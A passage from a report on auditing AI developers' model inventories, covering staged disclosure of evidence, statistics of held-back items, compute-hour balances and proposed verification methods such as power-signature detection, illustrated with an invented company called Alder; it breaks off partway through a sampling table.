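A kilogram of uranium can only be in one place, which is why South Africa's uranium records had to balance. Model weights are a file, and copying the file leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A well-run computer system would log the copying, but the company controls the system and may be able to alter the log. So an auditor who has counted every copy on the company's servers can't be sure there isn't another one elsewhere.

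When the OPCW watched Syria destroy 42 bombs, those bombs were permanently gone, but an auditor who watches an engineer delete a model learns only that one copy is gone. Witnessing the deletion is still useful because it establishes the date and makes a named person responsible for saying that no other copies remain, though the auditor is relying on that person's word.

Computing time is more like uranium, because a chip that spent an hour training one model can't have spent the same hour on something else. Auditors can therefore balance computing records, but the balance can only show that there was enough unexplained time to train a model, not where the model is now. It is also weak evidence about a stolen or copied model, since copying uses almost no computing time.

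Weapons programmes leave physical traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors in Syria could identify a chemical weapon from samples of barrels that had been in the ground for years. A deleted model leaves no comparable trace on site, so the auditor would have to look for its effects elsewhere, such as in test results, messages between staff, text the model wrote, or a model distilled from it. Visiting a data centre is also less informative than visiting a weapons plant, because the same racks of chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

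AI inventories also change much faster than weapons inventories. The OPCW has spent twelve years trying to establish what one government made, mostly before 2014, and the IAEA took about two years to reach its conclusion on South Africa. An AI developer can fine-tune a new variant within days, so if an auditor took two years to confirm a list, the company would have largely stopped using the models on it. The auditor therefore has to accept a less thorough check to finish in time.

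Finally, the Security Council backed UNSCOM, and Iraq couldn't freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied. Even so, Iraq kept its biological programme hidden for four years. An auditor working under a contract has no such power, and a company that dislikes the questions may be able to end the audit. The auditor does have better access to people. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days. Employees of an AI company can resign, hire a lawyer and talk to a regulator at much less risk than Iraqi scientists faced.

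## Running the requests in order, from open question to last piece of evidence

The interview experiments and the weapons inspections both support asking for a full list before revealing the evidence. The table lists eight proposed steps for doing this with an AI developer. They combine disclosure rules from the UK tax authority with methods that psychologists have tested on mock suspects, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

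| Step | What the auditor does | What to record | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the procedure and says that they hold evidence, but not which | The company's agreement or objections | The company rejects the terms |
| 2 | Asks for the whole inventory | The list exactly as it arrived, and who compiled it | The list reveals an immediate danger |
| 3 | Asks narrower questions that settle innocent explanations | Each answer, and who gave it | Another question would point to a source |
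| 4 | Reveals one piece of evidence in general terms and asks for the whole class of models it belongs to | The exact words used | The company shows that the evidence is wrong |
| 5 | Allows time for a new search and an amended list | Where the company searched, and the reason for each change | The deadline passes |
| 6 | Reveals more precise evidence about anything still missing | The reply to each statement before making the next | The company lists the model, or the next detail would expose a source |
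| 7 | Privately compares the amended list with the held-back items | Which items appear, and since which version | Nothing is missing; otherwise, return to step 3 once |
| 8 | Puts the closing question and asks for a signature | The final answer and the signed list | The company signs or refuses |

This sequence uses an invented developer, Alder, as its example. The auditor's evidence register covers twelve of Alder's models, and a neutral party time-stamped the register before the audit began.

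### Getting a first list (steps 1 to 3)

In step 1, the auditor explains the process to Alder: Alder will submit its full list, the auditor will then raise some evidence from other sources, and Alder will be able to respond before the auditor reports any gap. An honest company can use this to plan a proper search. A company that wants to hide a model learns that leaving it out is risky, but not whether the auditor knows about it.

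HMRC, the UK tax authority, opens some fraud cases in a similar way. Under a version of its Code of Practice 9 that applied until June 2023, it told people it suspected them of tax fraud and gave them 60 days to respond to an offer called the Contractual Disclosure Facility (CDF). If they fully disclosed their deliberate conduct, HMRC would not pursue a criminal investigation. According to HMRC's *Where CDF offer is made 30 June 2014 onwards*, this assurance covers only what the person discloses in a first outline, so someone who admits only what HMRC seems to know has no protection for the rest. An auditor can copy HMRC's open announcement but can't offer protection from prosecution.

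In step 2, the auditor asks for everything that meets the definition and gives no examples from the register. They should check the company's form for blanks and missing signatures as soon as it arrives, because these are usually clerical mistakes. Under HMRC's *Where CDF offer is made up to 29 June 2014*, a manual page for older cases, staff had to check the outline and tell any adviser about problems on the day it arrived. The taxpayer could send a corrected form within the original 60 days. An AI auditor should also keep the uncorrected version, because later comparisons depend on what the company listed before it saw any evidence.

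Sixty days would take up most of a short AI audit. Ten working days seems reasonable if the company keeps decent records, with more time for subsidiaries that keep their own.

Alder's first list contains eight models, all of which are in the register. Four others are missing.

| Missing model | Auditor's evidence | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| A protein model from the biology team | Slides from a public talk | Raise in general terms |
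| A materials model, fine-tuned for a customer | The customer's press release | Raise in general terms |
| The model behind "Quarry", a coding tool for data-centre staff | A former contractor | Hold back |
| An unfinished general-purpose model, in training since June | A slide that Alder showed privately to investors | Hold back |

Before revealing anything, the auditor writes down the innocent explanations for each gap and asks questions that would settle them, as in the police interviews. Alder may have left out customers' versions, treated coding tools as software, ignored unfinished training runs or never contacted the biology team. The auditor can ask about each of these without naming a model:

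- Does the list include models that you fine-tuned for customers?
- Which model does each internal coding tool run on?
- Does the list include unfinished training runs?
- Which teams supplied entries, and which did you not ask?

If Alder replies that it misread the definition and left out unfinished runs, it can correct the list, and the auditor has no reason to suspect anything worse. If it replies that the list includes every unfinished run, the missing one becomes harder to explain. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025) write in *Scientific Interrogation* that open questions tend to let lying suspects avoid a subject, while specific questions are more likely to produce a denial that contradicts the evidence.

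These questions can also give hints. Four questions that matched the four gaps would practically reveal what the auditor knew, so the auditor should include them in a longer standard set that every developer receives. The auditor should also note which questions touched on each held-back item. If Alder adds the unfinished model right after the question about unfinished runs, that is weaker evidence of its openness than if it had listed the model in the first place.

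In the example, Alder answers that the list is complete in all four respects and that its coding tools run on models already listed.

### Raising evidence in general terms (steps 4 and 5)

The auditor now says, "We have information that Alder has trained models for scientific work. Please list every model that you have trained or fine-tuned for a particular subject, customer or task." The first sentence applies to both science models without identifying either, and the request covers a much larger class of models.

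If the auditor asked only for scientific models, Alder could answer in full by adding two entries. The larger class also includes the model behind Quarry, which nobody has mentioned, so the auditor can use it to check whether Alder answered the question as asked. The unfinished model is general-purpose and falls outside the class, so it shows whether Alder went back and searched for everything.

Alder's lawyers will probably ask which model the auditor has in mind. The auditor should reply that the request covers every model in the class, and repeat that the information could be wrong. In writing, the auditor can easily keep the neutral tone of the gentler interviews that May and colleagues tested.

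In step 5, Alder gets another ten working days and must resubmit the entire list, because if it were asked only for additions, it could stop after dealing with the science models. It should also describe which storage systems its staff searched, which teams they asked, and what they counted as a match. HMRC's *Worldwide Disclosure Facility* gives taxpayers 90 days to prepare a disclosure and requires them to supply any extra information HMRC requests to check that the disclosure is accurate and complete. An AI auditor can use the description of the search for the same purpose. If Alder says its staff contacted the biology team on October 12, the auditor can ask that team to confirm it, whereas it has no way to test a statement like "We checked our records."

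The auditor shouldn't repeat steps 4 and 5 for every item in the register, because each round uses up evidence and shows the company more of the pattern. After two rounds, the remaining items are usually more useful as tests than as hints.

### Precise evidence, comparison and signature (steps 6 to 8)

If Alder adds both science models, the auditor can skip step 6. If it adds only the materials model and insists that it has no others, the auditor could first say that someone on Alder's biology team has spoken publicly about a model, then say that the talk was about proteins, and finally show the slides, waiting for a reply each time.

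CREST's *Proximity Based Evidence Disclosure* calls this "slicing" the evidence, and recommends pausing to explore anything new the person says. Some items have fewer slices than others. In CREST's mailroom example, the interviewer goes straight from saying that the suspect was holding something to saying that a camera recorded them with an envelope like the stolen one. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues add that weak, vague evidence is very difficult to reveal gradually. For example, the auditor can use a rumour that Alder "has something big" to choose questions in step 3, but should not present it as evidence.

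Before opening the amended list, the auditor should write down what each possible result would mean. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions and criteria for AI evaluations in advance, so that auditors don't fit their standards to the results. For Alder, the notes might look like this.

| What Alder adds | New total | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two science models | 10 | The list follows what the auditor revealed |
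| The science models and Quarry's model | 11 | Alder answered the question about specialised models but didn't search further |
| The science models and three trivial ones | 13 | Alder made the list longer without adding either held-back item |
| All four missing models | 12 | Alder searched properly, or somebody found out what was in the register |
| All four, and three models new to the auditor | 15 | Alder searched properly |

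The list of fifteen is the most reassuring because Alder could not have included the three extra models just by working out what the auditor knew, though Alder could still be hiding a sixteenth.

The list of ten suggests that Alder is hiding models, but an overworked employee could also have read the hint, added two models and stopped searching. How strongly the list points to hiding depends on how well an honest search works. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that Alder is hiding models. Suppose also that an honest search would find each held-back model 70% of the time, while a company hiding them would add each one only 10% of the time, because it doesn't suspect that the auditor knows about them.

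| Held-back models that appear | Chance if honest | Chance if hiding | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 81% | 69% |
| One | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Both | 49% | 1% | Under 1% |

These percentages are invented, and they assume that a search finds or misses each model independently. If Alder keeps both models' records in one archive, an honest search would miss both whenever staff forgot that archive, which would happen 30% of the time. The suspicion would then rise only to 40%, so the auditor should ask where the records are kept before drawing a conclusion.

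The auditor makes this comparison privately. May and colleagues' interviewers told suspects whether their answers fitted the evidence. An auditor can do the same with evidence they have already revealed, but confirming that an answer fits a held-back item would reveal to Alder what the auditor knows and possibly who told them.

If a held-back item is still missing, the auditor can return to step 3 once with narrower questions, or reveal the item if the source has agreed. If neither is possible, the auditor should limit the conclusion and say that they could not confirm the list was complete, but they don't have to say why.

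Step 8 begins with the catch-all question about anything else the auditor would want to know. It's best to ask this before Alder learns how the comparison went, and to add a question about an area where the auditor has no evidence. Alder's senior managers then sign the final list and a page giving the reason for each change since the first version.

HMRC's final stage also requires more than an admission. Taxpayers must sign and date a schedule of all the financial accounts they held during the period of the fraud, along with a certificate of full disclosure, according to the manual text in Fiscari's *What is the Contractual Disclosure Facility*. The schedule includes accounts unconnected to the fraud, which gives HMRC a list to compare with other records. HMRC later added a requirement to attend meetings, according to Buzzacott's *HMRC has updated the terms of its Contractual Disclosure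 Facility (CDF)*. Meetings would also be useful in an AI audit, because the heads of research and computing would have to explain the list without lawyers drafting their answers.

A company may refuse a request at any step. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and that an arbitrator should settle disputes. The inference should go no further than the refusal supports. If Alder won't let anyone question its biology team, the auditor can report that the list is unverified for that team, but not that the team has a secret model.

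### What a perfect score proves

Held-back items allow a simple calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the company omits any given model, and *k* the number of held-back items. If each omission is independent of the others, the chance that all *k* items appear on the list is:

(1 − *q*)^*k*

If a company omits 26% of its models, the chance that its inventory lists all ten of the auditor's items is 0.74^10, or about 5%. So if all ten appear, the auditor can reject omission rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

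| Held-back items, all on the list | Omission rates the auditor can reject |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |

A score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence of a complete inventory than it sounds. A company that omitted 10% of its models, or four out of forty, would still get a perfect score 35% of the time. The calculation also gives every model equal weight, so a company that omitted only 5% of its models could be leaving out the most dangerous one.

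The first list gives Alder's auditor the best data, because the auditor had not yet revealed any of the twelve items. Eight appeared on the list, which suggests an omission rate of about a third, though with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 65%. By step 7 only two unmentioned items remain, and even if both appear, the auditor can rule out only very high omission rates. This is a good reason to record the first list carefully and to reveal as little as possible before it arrives.

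The assumption that items are omitted independently is also doubtful. If Alder forgot to ask its biology team, it may have omitted all five of that team's models through one mistake. The auditor would then learn little more from five held-back items from that team than from one, so it is better to choose items from different teams, years and storage systems.

### When the company can guess the items

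The calculation fails if the company can tell which models the auditor is likely to know about. Suppose a company has forty models, and twenty-five of them have left some public trace, such as a paper or a job advertisement. The company lists those twenty-five and hides the other fifteen. An auditor whose ten items all come from public sources will find every one on the list and reject omission rates above 26%, although the true rate is 37.5%. Adding more items from public sources wouldn't help, because all twenty-five models with a public trace are on the list.

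The formula assumes that the held-back items are a random sample of all the company's models. In practice, auditors hear about models that are widely used, have drawn complaints or have appeared in a publication. The company is also more likely to remember those models, so the score can overstate how complete the inventory is even when nobody is hiding anything.

One remedy is to test how easy the items are to guess. The auditor gives a colleague who has never seen the register two days to search public sources and list the models that an auditor would probably know about. The auditor then leaves any held-back item on that list out of the calculation. For Alder, the colleague would probably find the protein and materials models but not Quarry or the investors' slide. The company may still be able to guess the remaining items, because it knows things the colleague doesn't, such as who has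 resigned and what it has shown to investors.

Guessing also affects how much Alder's amended list should reassure the auditor, and two items that the company could not have guessed are better evidence than twenty that it could. If a company with something to hide had a 60% chance of guessing and adding each held-back model, instead of 10%, finding both on the list would lower the auditor's suspicion only from 20% to about 16%.

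### Forgotten, differently defined or deliberate

When a model is missing, the auditor needs a question that an honest company and a dishonest one would answer differently. It is better to ask about something the stated reason would have caused than to ask "Why did you leave it out?", because either company could easily answer "we forgot."

| Possible cause | Next question | What would support it | What would count against it |
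|---|---|---|---|
| The company forgot the model | Which records did you search, and what else do the unsearched ones contain? | Other models from the same place are missing too | The search covered the place where the model's records are |
| The company used a different definition | Which words led you to exclude it, and what else did you exclude for that reason? | A note from before step 4 that applies the same rule to similar models | Similar models are on the list |
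| The company left it out on purpose | Who decided what went on the list, and may we see the earlier drafts? | The model was in a draft and somebody removed it without a reason | No one who worked on the list knew about the model |
| The auditor's evidence is wrong | If this model existed, where would it have left records? | Those records exist and contain no trace of it | The records are missing for just those dates |

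A developer that forgets one model has usually forgotten related ones too. If Alder says that it overlooked the protein model because the biology team stores its work separately, the team's other models should also be missing from the list. If only the protein model is missing, separate storage doesn't explain the omission.

A company that defines a term differently from the auditor should apply its definition consistently. Alder might say it left out Quarry's model because it considers Quarry software. That is believable if Alder also left out its three other coding tools, but much less so if it listed them. It also matters when the company adopted the definition, because it can easily invent one after it learns what the auditor has found.

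Evidence of a deliberate omission usually comes from people and drafts. In step 3, Alder answered that its coding tools run on listed models, which was false. The employee who wrote the answer may not have known about Quarry, so the auditor should ask the data-centre team which models it uses and whether anyone has asked it before. If the team says that it reported Quarry's model and the legal department removed it, ignorance no longer explains the omission. If nobody contacted the team, the false answer was careless, and the auditor should expect other careless answers.

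Changes in the company's account are weaker evidence. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues warn that inconsistencies can come from ordinary forgetting, and several people at a company may each remember a different part of what happened.

A developer may also deliberately omit a model for reasons unrelated to danger. Clemens and Grolig (2019) studied this complication with 94 mock suspects, all innocent of the crime under investigation, who had been at the scene. Half had gone there to do something else unlawful. Alder might similarly hide the materials model because it trained the model on data it had no right to use. The list would still be incomplete, and Alder would still have misled the auditor, but the omission would be poor evidence that the model was dangerous.

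The auditor can test for such motives by asking whether Alder would list anything more if only one named person could read the entry. A company worried about confidentiality has a reason to accept that condition. If Alder accepts, the auditor should record the gap as withheld and then resolved, which is fairer than calling it concealment.

If the answers don't settle the cause of a gap, the auditor should report the gap and the explanations that remain possible. Choosing the most likely explanation could turn a guess about motive into an official finding.

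### When to reveal everything at once

The alternative is to hand over the whole register with the first request, which is much faster. Alder's audit takes about seven weeks: two for the first list, one for questions, two for the amended list, and two for the remaining steps. With full disclosure, it could take three weeks, and the final list would be less out of date.

Full disclosure also looks fairer. People generally think that someone under suspicion should know the case against them, and employees who learn that the auditor held evidence back may feel tricked. The warning in step 1 answers part of this objection, and a chance to respond before the report comes out can answer the rest. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with their responses on the record. An auditor using the eight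 steps should therefore show Alder the evidence behind any gap, or a summary that protects the source, before reporting the gap. If even a summary would be too dangerous for the source, the auditor shouldn't report the gap as a finding. Evidence about models that Alder listed can stay private, because nobody is using it to accuse Alder of anything.

When danger is immediate, the auditor should disclose it in full at once. If they learn that an undeclared model is running without supervision, that thieves are copying its weights, or that Alder is about to release it without testing for a known hazard, someone at the company needs to act that day. Spending another month testing Alder's honesty would be irresponsible. The auditor can still keep unrelated items for later and reveal only which model is dangerous, where it is and why they are concerned. They should contact a person with the authority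 to shut the model down, who may not be the person filling in the form.

Full disclosure also makes sense when the auditor has little to lose by it, either because all the evidence is public and the company could guess it anyway, or because both sides mainly want to repair bad records.

If Alder saw all twelve items at the start, it would probably return a list of twelve, and the auditor couldn't tell whether it had twelve models or fifteen. In the interview experiments, people who saw the evidence early showed the same pattern. According to *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, trying to overwhelm people with evidence early also often produces unreliable statements. This could happen even at an honest company. If the contractor had confused Quarry with another tool, an employee working through the auditor's list might copy the mistake into the declaration, and two sources would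 then seem to agree.

The stepwise method is therefore worth the extra weeks in a routine audit, though the advantage is smaller for a company with few models and good records.

### Why the auditor should never bluff

Bluffing, which means claiming or implying evidence that the auditor doesn't have, can make innocent people confess. Auditors may be tempted to bluff in step 6, when the evidence runs out and the company still denies having the model. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin in which students typed letters until the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter accused them of pressing a forbidden key. None of the students in the analysis had pressed it. Even so, 27% signed a confession when the experimenter used no special tactic, and 87% signed when the experimenter claimed that a server had recorded every keystroke and that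 someone could check it later.

Each group had only about fifteen students, and little was at stake. A second experiment, with 38 students, also found more false confessions after a bluff. Perillo and Kassin suggest that innocent people expect the promised evidence to clear them, so signing seems harmless. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the American cases in which DNA evidence later cleared a convicted person. It recommends banning police from presenting false evidence.

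A company with lawyers is less likely to confess to something it didn't do. Still, a manager who is told that electricity records prove a second training run might add a vague entry to end the argument, assuming somebody will correct it later. The auditor would then waste time on a model that doesn't exist, and the declaration would be less accurate than before.

Bluffing also works badly against a company that is hiding something, because the company knows what it has. If the auditor claims to have seen test results for a model that Alder never tested, Alder will know the auditor is guessing. Developers talk to each other, so one exposed bluff could weaken the auditor's position in later audits.

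Withholding evidence is different, provided that everything the auditor says is true. The auditor can say "We hold evidence that we have not shown you" if they do hold some, but not "We know about all your models", because they can't know that. An auditor who has only public information should leave out the statement in step 1 that they hold undisclosed evidence, or tell every developer that they may or may not have other sources.

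The auditor should take the same care with evidence they expect to get. CREST's article distinguishes available evidence, such as a video that investigators have watched, from potential evidence, such as a DNA sample that no laboratory has processed. An auditor who says "Your computing logs will show the missing run" before seeing the logs is treating potential evidence as available, much as the experimenter did with the keystrokes. The auditor can say that they plan to examine the logs, and should say so in step 1, when the statement describes the procedure and doesn't pressure anyone to admit to a particular model.

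## Checking the list against computing records and estimating what is missing

After the eight steps, the auditor has a signed list, but can only use the held-back items to test it for models the auditor already knew about. Other models may still have left records. Training a model uses computing time, storage and staff, and the company tracks all three for its own reasons, such as paying bills and controlling access to files.

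### Testing in two directions

To check a warehouse's stock list, an auditor picks some items from the list and looks for them in the warehouse. Accountants call this vouching, and it shows whether the listed goods exist. The auditor then picks some goods from the shelves and looks for them on the list. This is called tracing, and it shows whether the list left anything out. Vouching can't reveal goods that nobody recorded, because it starts from the list.

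Suppose Alder's amended list has ten entries but still lacks the model behind Quarry and the unfinished general-purpose model. The auditor starts with the entry for the materials model, finds the weights file, compares its digital fingerprint with the declared one and finds the training jobs on the declared dates. All ten entries could pass this test. The auditor then picks a job at random, one from July that used 8,000 chips, and asks Alder which entry it belongs to. If the job trained the unfinished model, Alder cannot name an entry.

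Tracing can also protect sources. An auditor who finds a group of staff with access to something called Quarry can ask about it without relying on the former contractor. But the sample has to be random, because if the auditor went straight to the data-centre team's records, Alder might guess that someone from that team had talked.

The company shouldn't choose which records the auditor sees, because it could leave out the same models it left off the list. The auditor should draw the sample from the full log, after checking that the log is complete. Job numbers usually run in sequence, so missing numbers may mean somebody deleted entries. The hours in the log should also roughly match the site's electricity use and the bills for any rented computers.

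### Records that can lead to an unlisted model

| Record | What it contains | Sign of an omission | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long | A long job on many chips matches no declared training run | Computers that the scheduler doesn't control |
| Stored weights | The size, date and fingerprint of each file | A large file matches no declared fingerprint | Deleted models and copies stored elsewhere |
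| Access permissions | Who may use each model | Staff have access to a model with no entry | Models that staff share informally |
| Evaluation logs | The model, test, date and score | A score belongs to an undeclared model | Models that nobody tested |
| Invoices | Payments for rented computers, data and outside testing | The company paid for work on a project with no entry | Work done entirely in-house |

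Stored weights are the most direct evidence, because the file is the model. An evaluation log is nearly as good, since it usually means the model existed, and the score also gives some indication of what the model can do. Invoices are useful because an auditor can compare them with the supplier's copies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat financial audits only as a supplement to stronger checks, because a company can forge documents. They add that forgery is harder when staff have a safe way to report it.

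The auditor can find some signs of gaps by comparing the entries with each other. A fine-tuned model may have a parent that isn't on the list, or a model may have test scores from before its declared training began. As with other gaps, the auditor should ask about innocent causes first.

### The compute balance

The auditor can also start from the total computing time. Accelerators are the specialised chips that do most of the work in AI, and an accelerator-hour is one of them available for one hour. The residual compute is the time that no declared use explains:

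residual = accelerator-hours available − accelerator-hours explained

In this invented example, Alder has 100,000 accelerators and the auditor examines 90 days. The available time is 100,000 × 90 × 24, or 216 million accelerator-hours.

| Declared use | Accelerator-hours | Records that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training listed models | 92 million | Job logs and saved checkpoints |
| Answering customers' questions | 78 million | Usage and billing records |
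| Small experiments and tests | 26 million | Job logs |
| Repairs and idle time | 9 million | Maintenance records |
| **Total explained** | **205 million** | |
| **Residual** | **11 million (5%)** | None |

To find out how large a model the residual could have trained, the auditor multiplies it by the 3,600 seconds in an hour and by the speed of the chips. If each accelerator averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, the result is:

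11 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

This is above 10^25, the amount of training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching California's threshold would take about 69 million accelerator-hours, nearly a third of Alder's total.

The measurements are never exact, and a 3% error in the total would be about 6.5 million accelerator-hours. The true residual could then be anywhere from 4.5 million to 17.5 million. The auditor can be sure only of the lower figure, which is enough for about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, less than the EU threshold. To show that the residual exceeds the threshold, the auditor would have to get the error below about 1.9%. That is difficult, since Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, as Baker and colleagues note.

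### Checking the time that the company has explained

A small residual is reassuring only if the explanations for the other hours are true. Suppose Alder says that the 92 million hours of training went into models that needed 10^26 operations in total. At the expected speed, that training should have taken only 69 million hours. The other 23 million may have been lost to crashes and slow connections between chips, or used to train a model that isn't on the list. Those 23 million hours are twice the residual, but the table lists them as explained.

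Auditors will find it difficult to estimate how long a job should have taken. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip can do anything from less than 1% to about 90% of the work it is theoretically capable of, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. Chips also repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the auditor makes no allowance for repetition, an honest company will seem to have left 5 × 10^24 operations undeclared. If the allowance is too large, the auditor could mistake undeclared work for repetition.

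Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to look for undeclared work. The auditor can calculate how long the declared jobs would have taken if they had run efficiently, and question any that took much longer. They can estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, and limit how much repetition the company may claim. Or they can compare the detailed pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce. All three need better models of how chips behave than anyone has yet published, so for now the simplest check is to compare a slow run with the company's other runs on the same chips.

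### What a residual can reveal

The auditor can learn more from where and when the unexplained hours occurred than from their total. Eleven million accelerator-hours could be 5% of every chip's time over the 90 days, which would suggest idle gaps or poor measurement. They could also be 20,000 neighbouring chips working continuously for 23 days, which looks much more like a training run. In that case the auditor should ask for the job logs, the names of the users and any files those chips saved.

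Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspector first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or team more closely, then asks for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the company switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Their proposal is for treaties between countries. An auditor working under a contract can ask for clarification and investigate more closely, but will need the contract to provide for more intrusive access and is unlikely to get the power to have chips switched off.

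Fine-tuning or distilling a model can take too little compute for the compute balance to detect. The fine-tuning that produced Heron's coding tool, Sparrow, took 3 × 10^23 operations. All of Alder's accelerators working together could do that in about two hours, using 0.1% of the 90-day total. The 3% measurement error is about thirty times larger. To find models like these, the auditor has to rely on stored weights, permissions, evaluation logs and staff.

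A long training run may also span several audit periods. If Alder had the same residual every quarter, it would add up to 10^26 operations in just over a year and a half. The auditor should therefore keep the figures from each period and add them together.

The balance covers only the computers the auditor knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about treaties, where checks on how countries use their chips depend on how much of the total stock is monitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that if an agreement sets a compute threshold, inspectors must verify all computing above it. An inventory auditor should therefore look for chips that the company rents or its subsidiaries own, as well as those in its main data centres.

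Export controls might eventually help with this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where chips are, who is using them and whether the use is allowed. Accredited private auditors could do some of this work. If the law let an inventory auditor see the resulting records, the auditor could use them to find chips that a developer didn't mention.

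### Proposals for large-scale verification

The most detailed proposals for checking computing records come from research on international agreements. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the work happened as described and that the resulting models follow the rules. For undeclared uses, they have to account for the chips in known data centres and look for hidden ones. In an inventory audit, the first check mostly tests whether the list is correct, and the second tests whether it is complete.

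A system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones. A country that wanted to break the rules would use a hidden data centre, so its chance of getting caught would be about 30%.

Their answer is to build six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem:

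- **Security features in the chips** would make each chip keep a trustworthy record of its own work.
- **Network taps** would copy some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors** would measure power use and other physical signs from outside the chips.
- **Whistleblower programmes** would give staff a protected way to report violations.
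- **Staff interviews** might reveal contradictions, even when nobody intends to report anything.
- **National intelligence agencies** would collect evidence without the other side's help.

The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, and an auditor could use the first two now. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people have an advantage when a project is large, because many people would have to keep quiet to hide it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A small fine-tuned model, however, might involve only a handful of people.

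One of their suggestions for whistleblower programmes would work well for inventories. Employees would meet the inspector privately, read the parts of the declaration that concern their work, and say whether anything is wrong. The company would send many employees, and every meeting would last the same time, so that managers couldn't tell who had reported a problem. This is a form of tracing that starts from what people remember. At Alder, someone from the data-centre team would probably notice that Quarry's model was missing.

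The framework covers only thousands of advanced chips working for several months. At the speed in Alder's example, 5,000 chips would perform about 10^25 operations in 60 days, so the framework would miss many of the same small models as the compute balance. It is also a working paper without formal peer review. Miles Brundage co-wrote it, so its support for compute accounting is not independent of the support in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

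An auditor checking a single company's inventory can usually trust that company's suppliers more than Baker and colleagues do. They assume that a government might have chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies all working together to deceive inspectors. If a cloud provider has no stake in the audit's result, its usage records may be good enough without special sensors.

### Which methods are ready

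Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many verification methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Their time estimates cover both designing a method and putting it in place.

| Method | Feasibility | Time | Use in an inventory audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Establishes the total available time |
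| Keeping a detailed register of training runs | High | Under 1 year | Supplies the declared uses |
| Recording the power and network patterns of approved work | High | Under 2 years | Shows when chips may be doing something else |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Gives the residual |
| Re-running parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years | Tests whether a declared run happened |
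| Attaching tamper-resistant monitors to chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Reports or limits what chips do |

These ratings are optimistic because Scher and Thiergart assume political will similar to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, and they conclude that the vast majority of the methods they discuss need years of research before anyone can use them.

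In the table, methods for keeping records are generally closer to being ready than methods for proving that the records are true. In re-running, for example, the company saves checkpoints during training, along with the data and settings it used. The inspector picks a short segment at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This takes a small fraction of the original computing power, but rival countries would need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. An auditor could try a simpler version on the company's own computers, but would then have to trust those computers.

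The later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It counts as near-term options chip registers and methods for classifying what chips are doing. It says that on-chip meters that count operations, and formal proofs that a training run happened as claimed, still need research.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If an inspector later asked, the company would have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This would be tracing on a very large scale, using network traffic instead of job logs.

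Power meters are a simpler option. During training, many chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, while answering customers' questions produces no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It needs only one meter for the site, read at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1%. Over a full day, it still caught at least 87% of runs when the operator used the most effective disguise tested.

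All of these results come from simulated data, so the detector may do worse at a real site. If the auditor checked every five-minute period separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. In the simulations, the training run the detector had to find used most of the site's computing power, and smaller training jobs ran in the background with or without it. The method could therefore help test a claim that a data centre only answers customers' questions, but it would be much less useful at a site where the company openly trains models.

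### How many records to check

A large developer may have millions of job records, too many to check by hand. An auditor can decide how many to check using discovery sampling, a method from financial auditing that relies on the same calculation used for the held-back items. If 1% of the records point to undeclared models, the chance that a random sample of 299 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95%.

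| Share of records that point to undeclared models | Records needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
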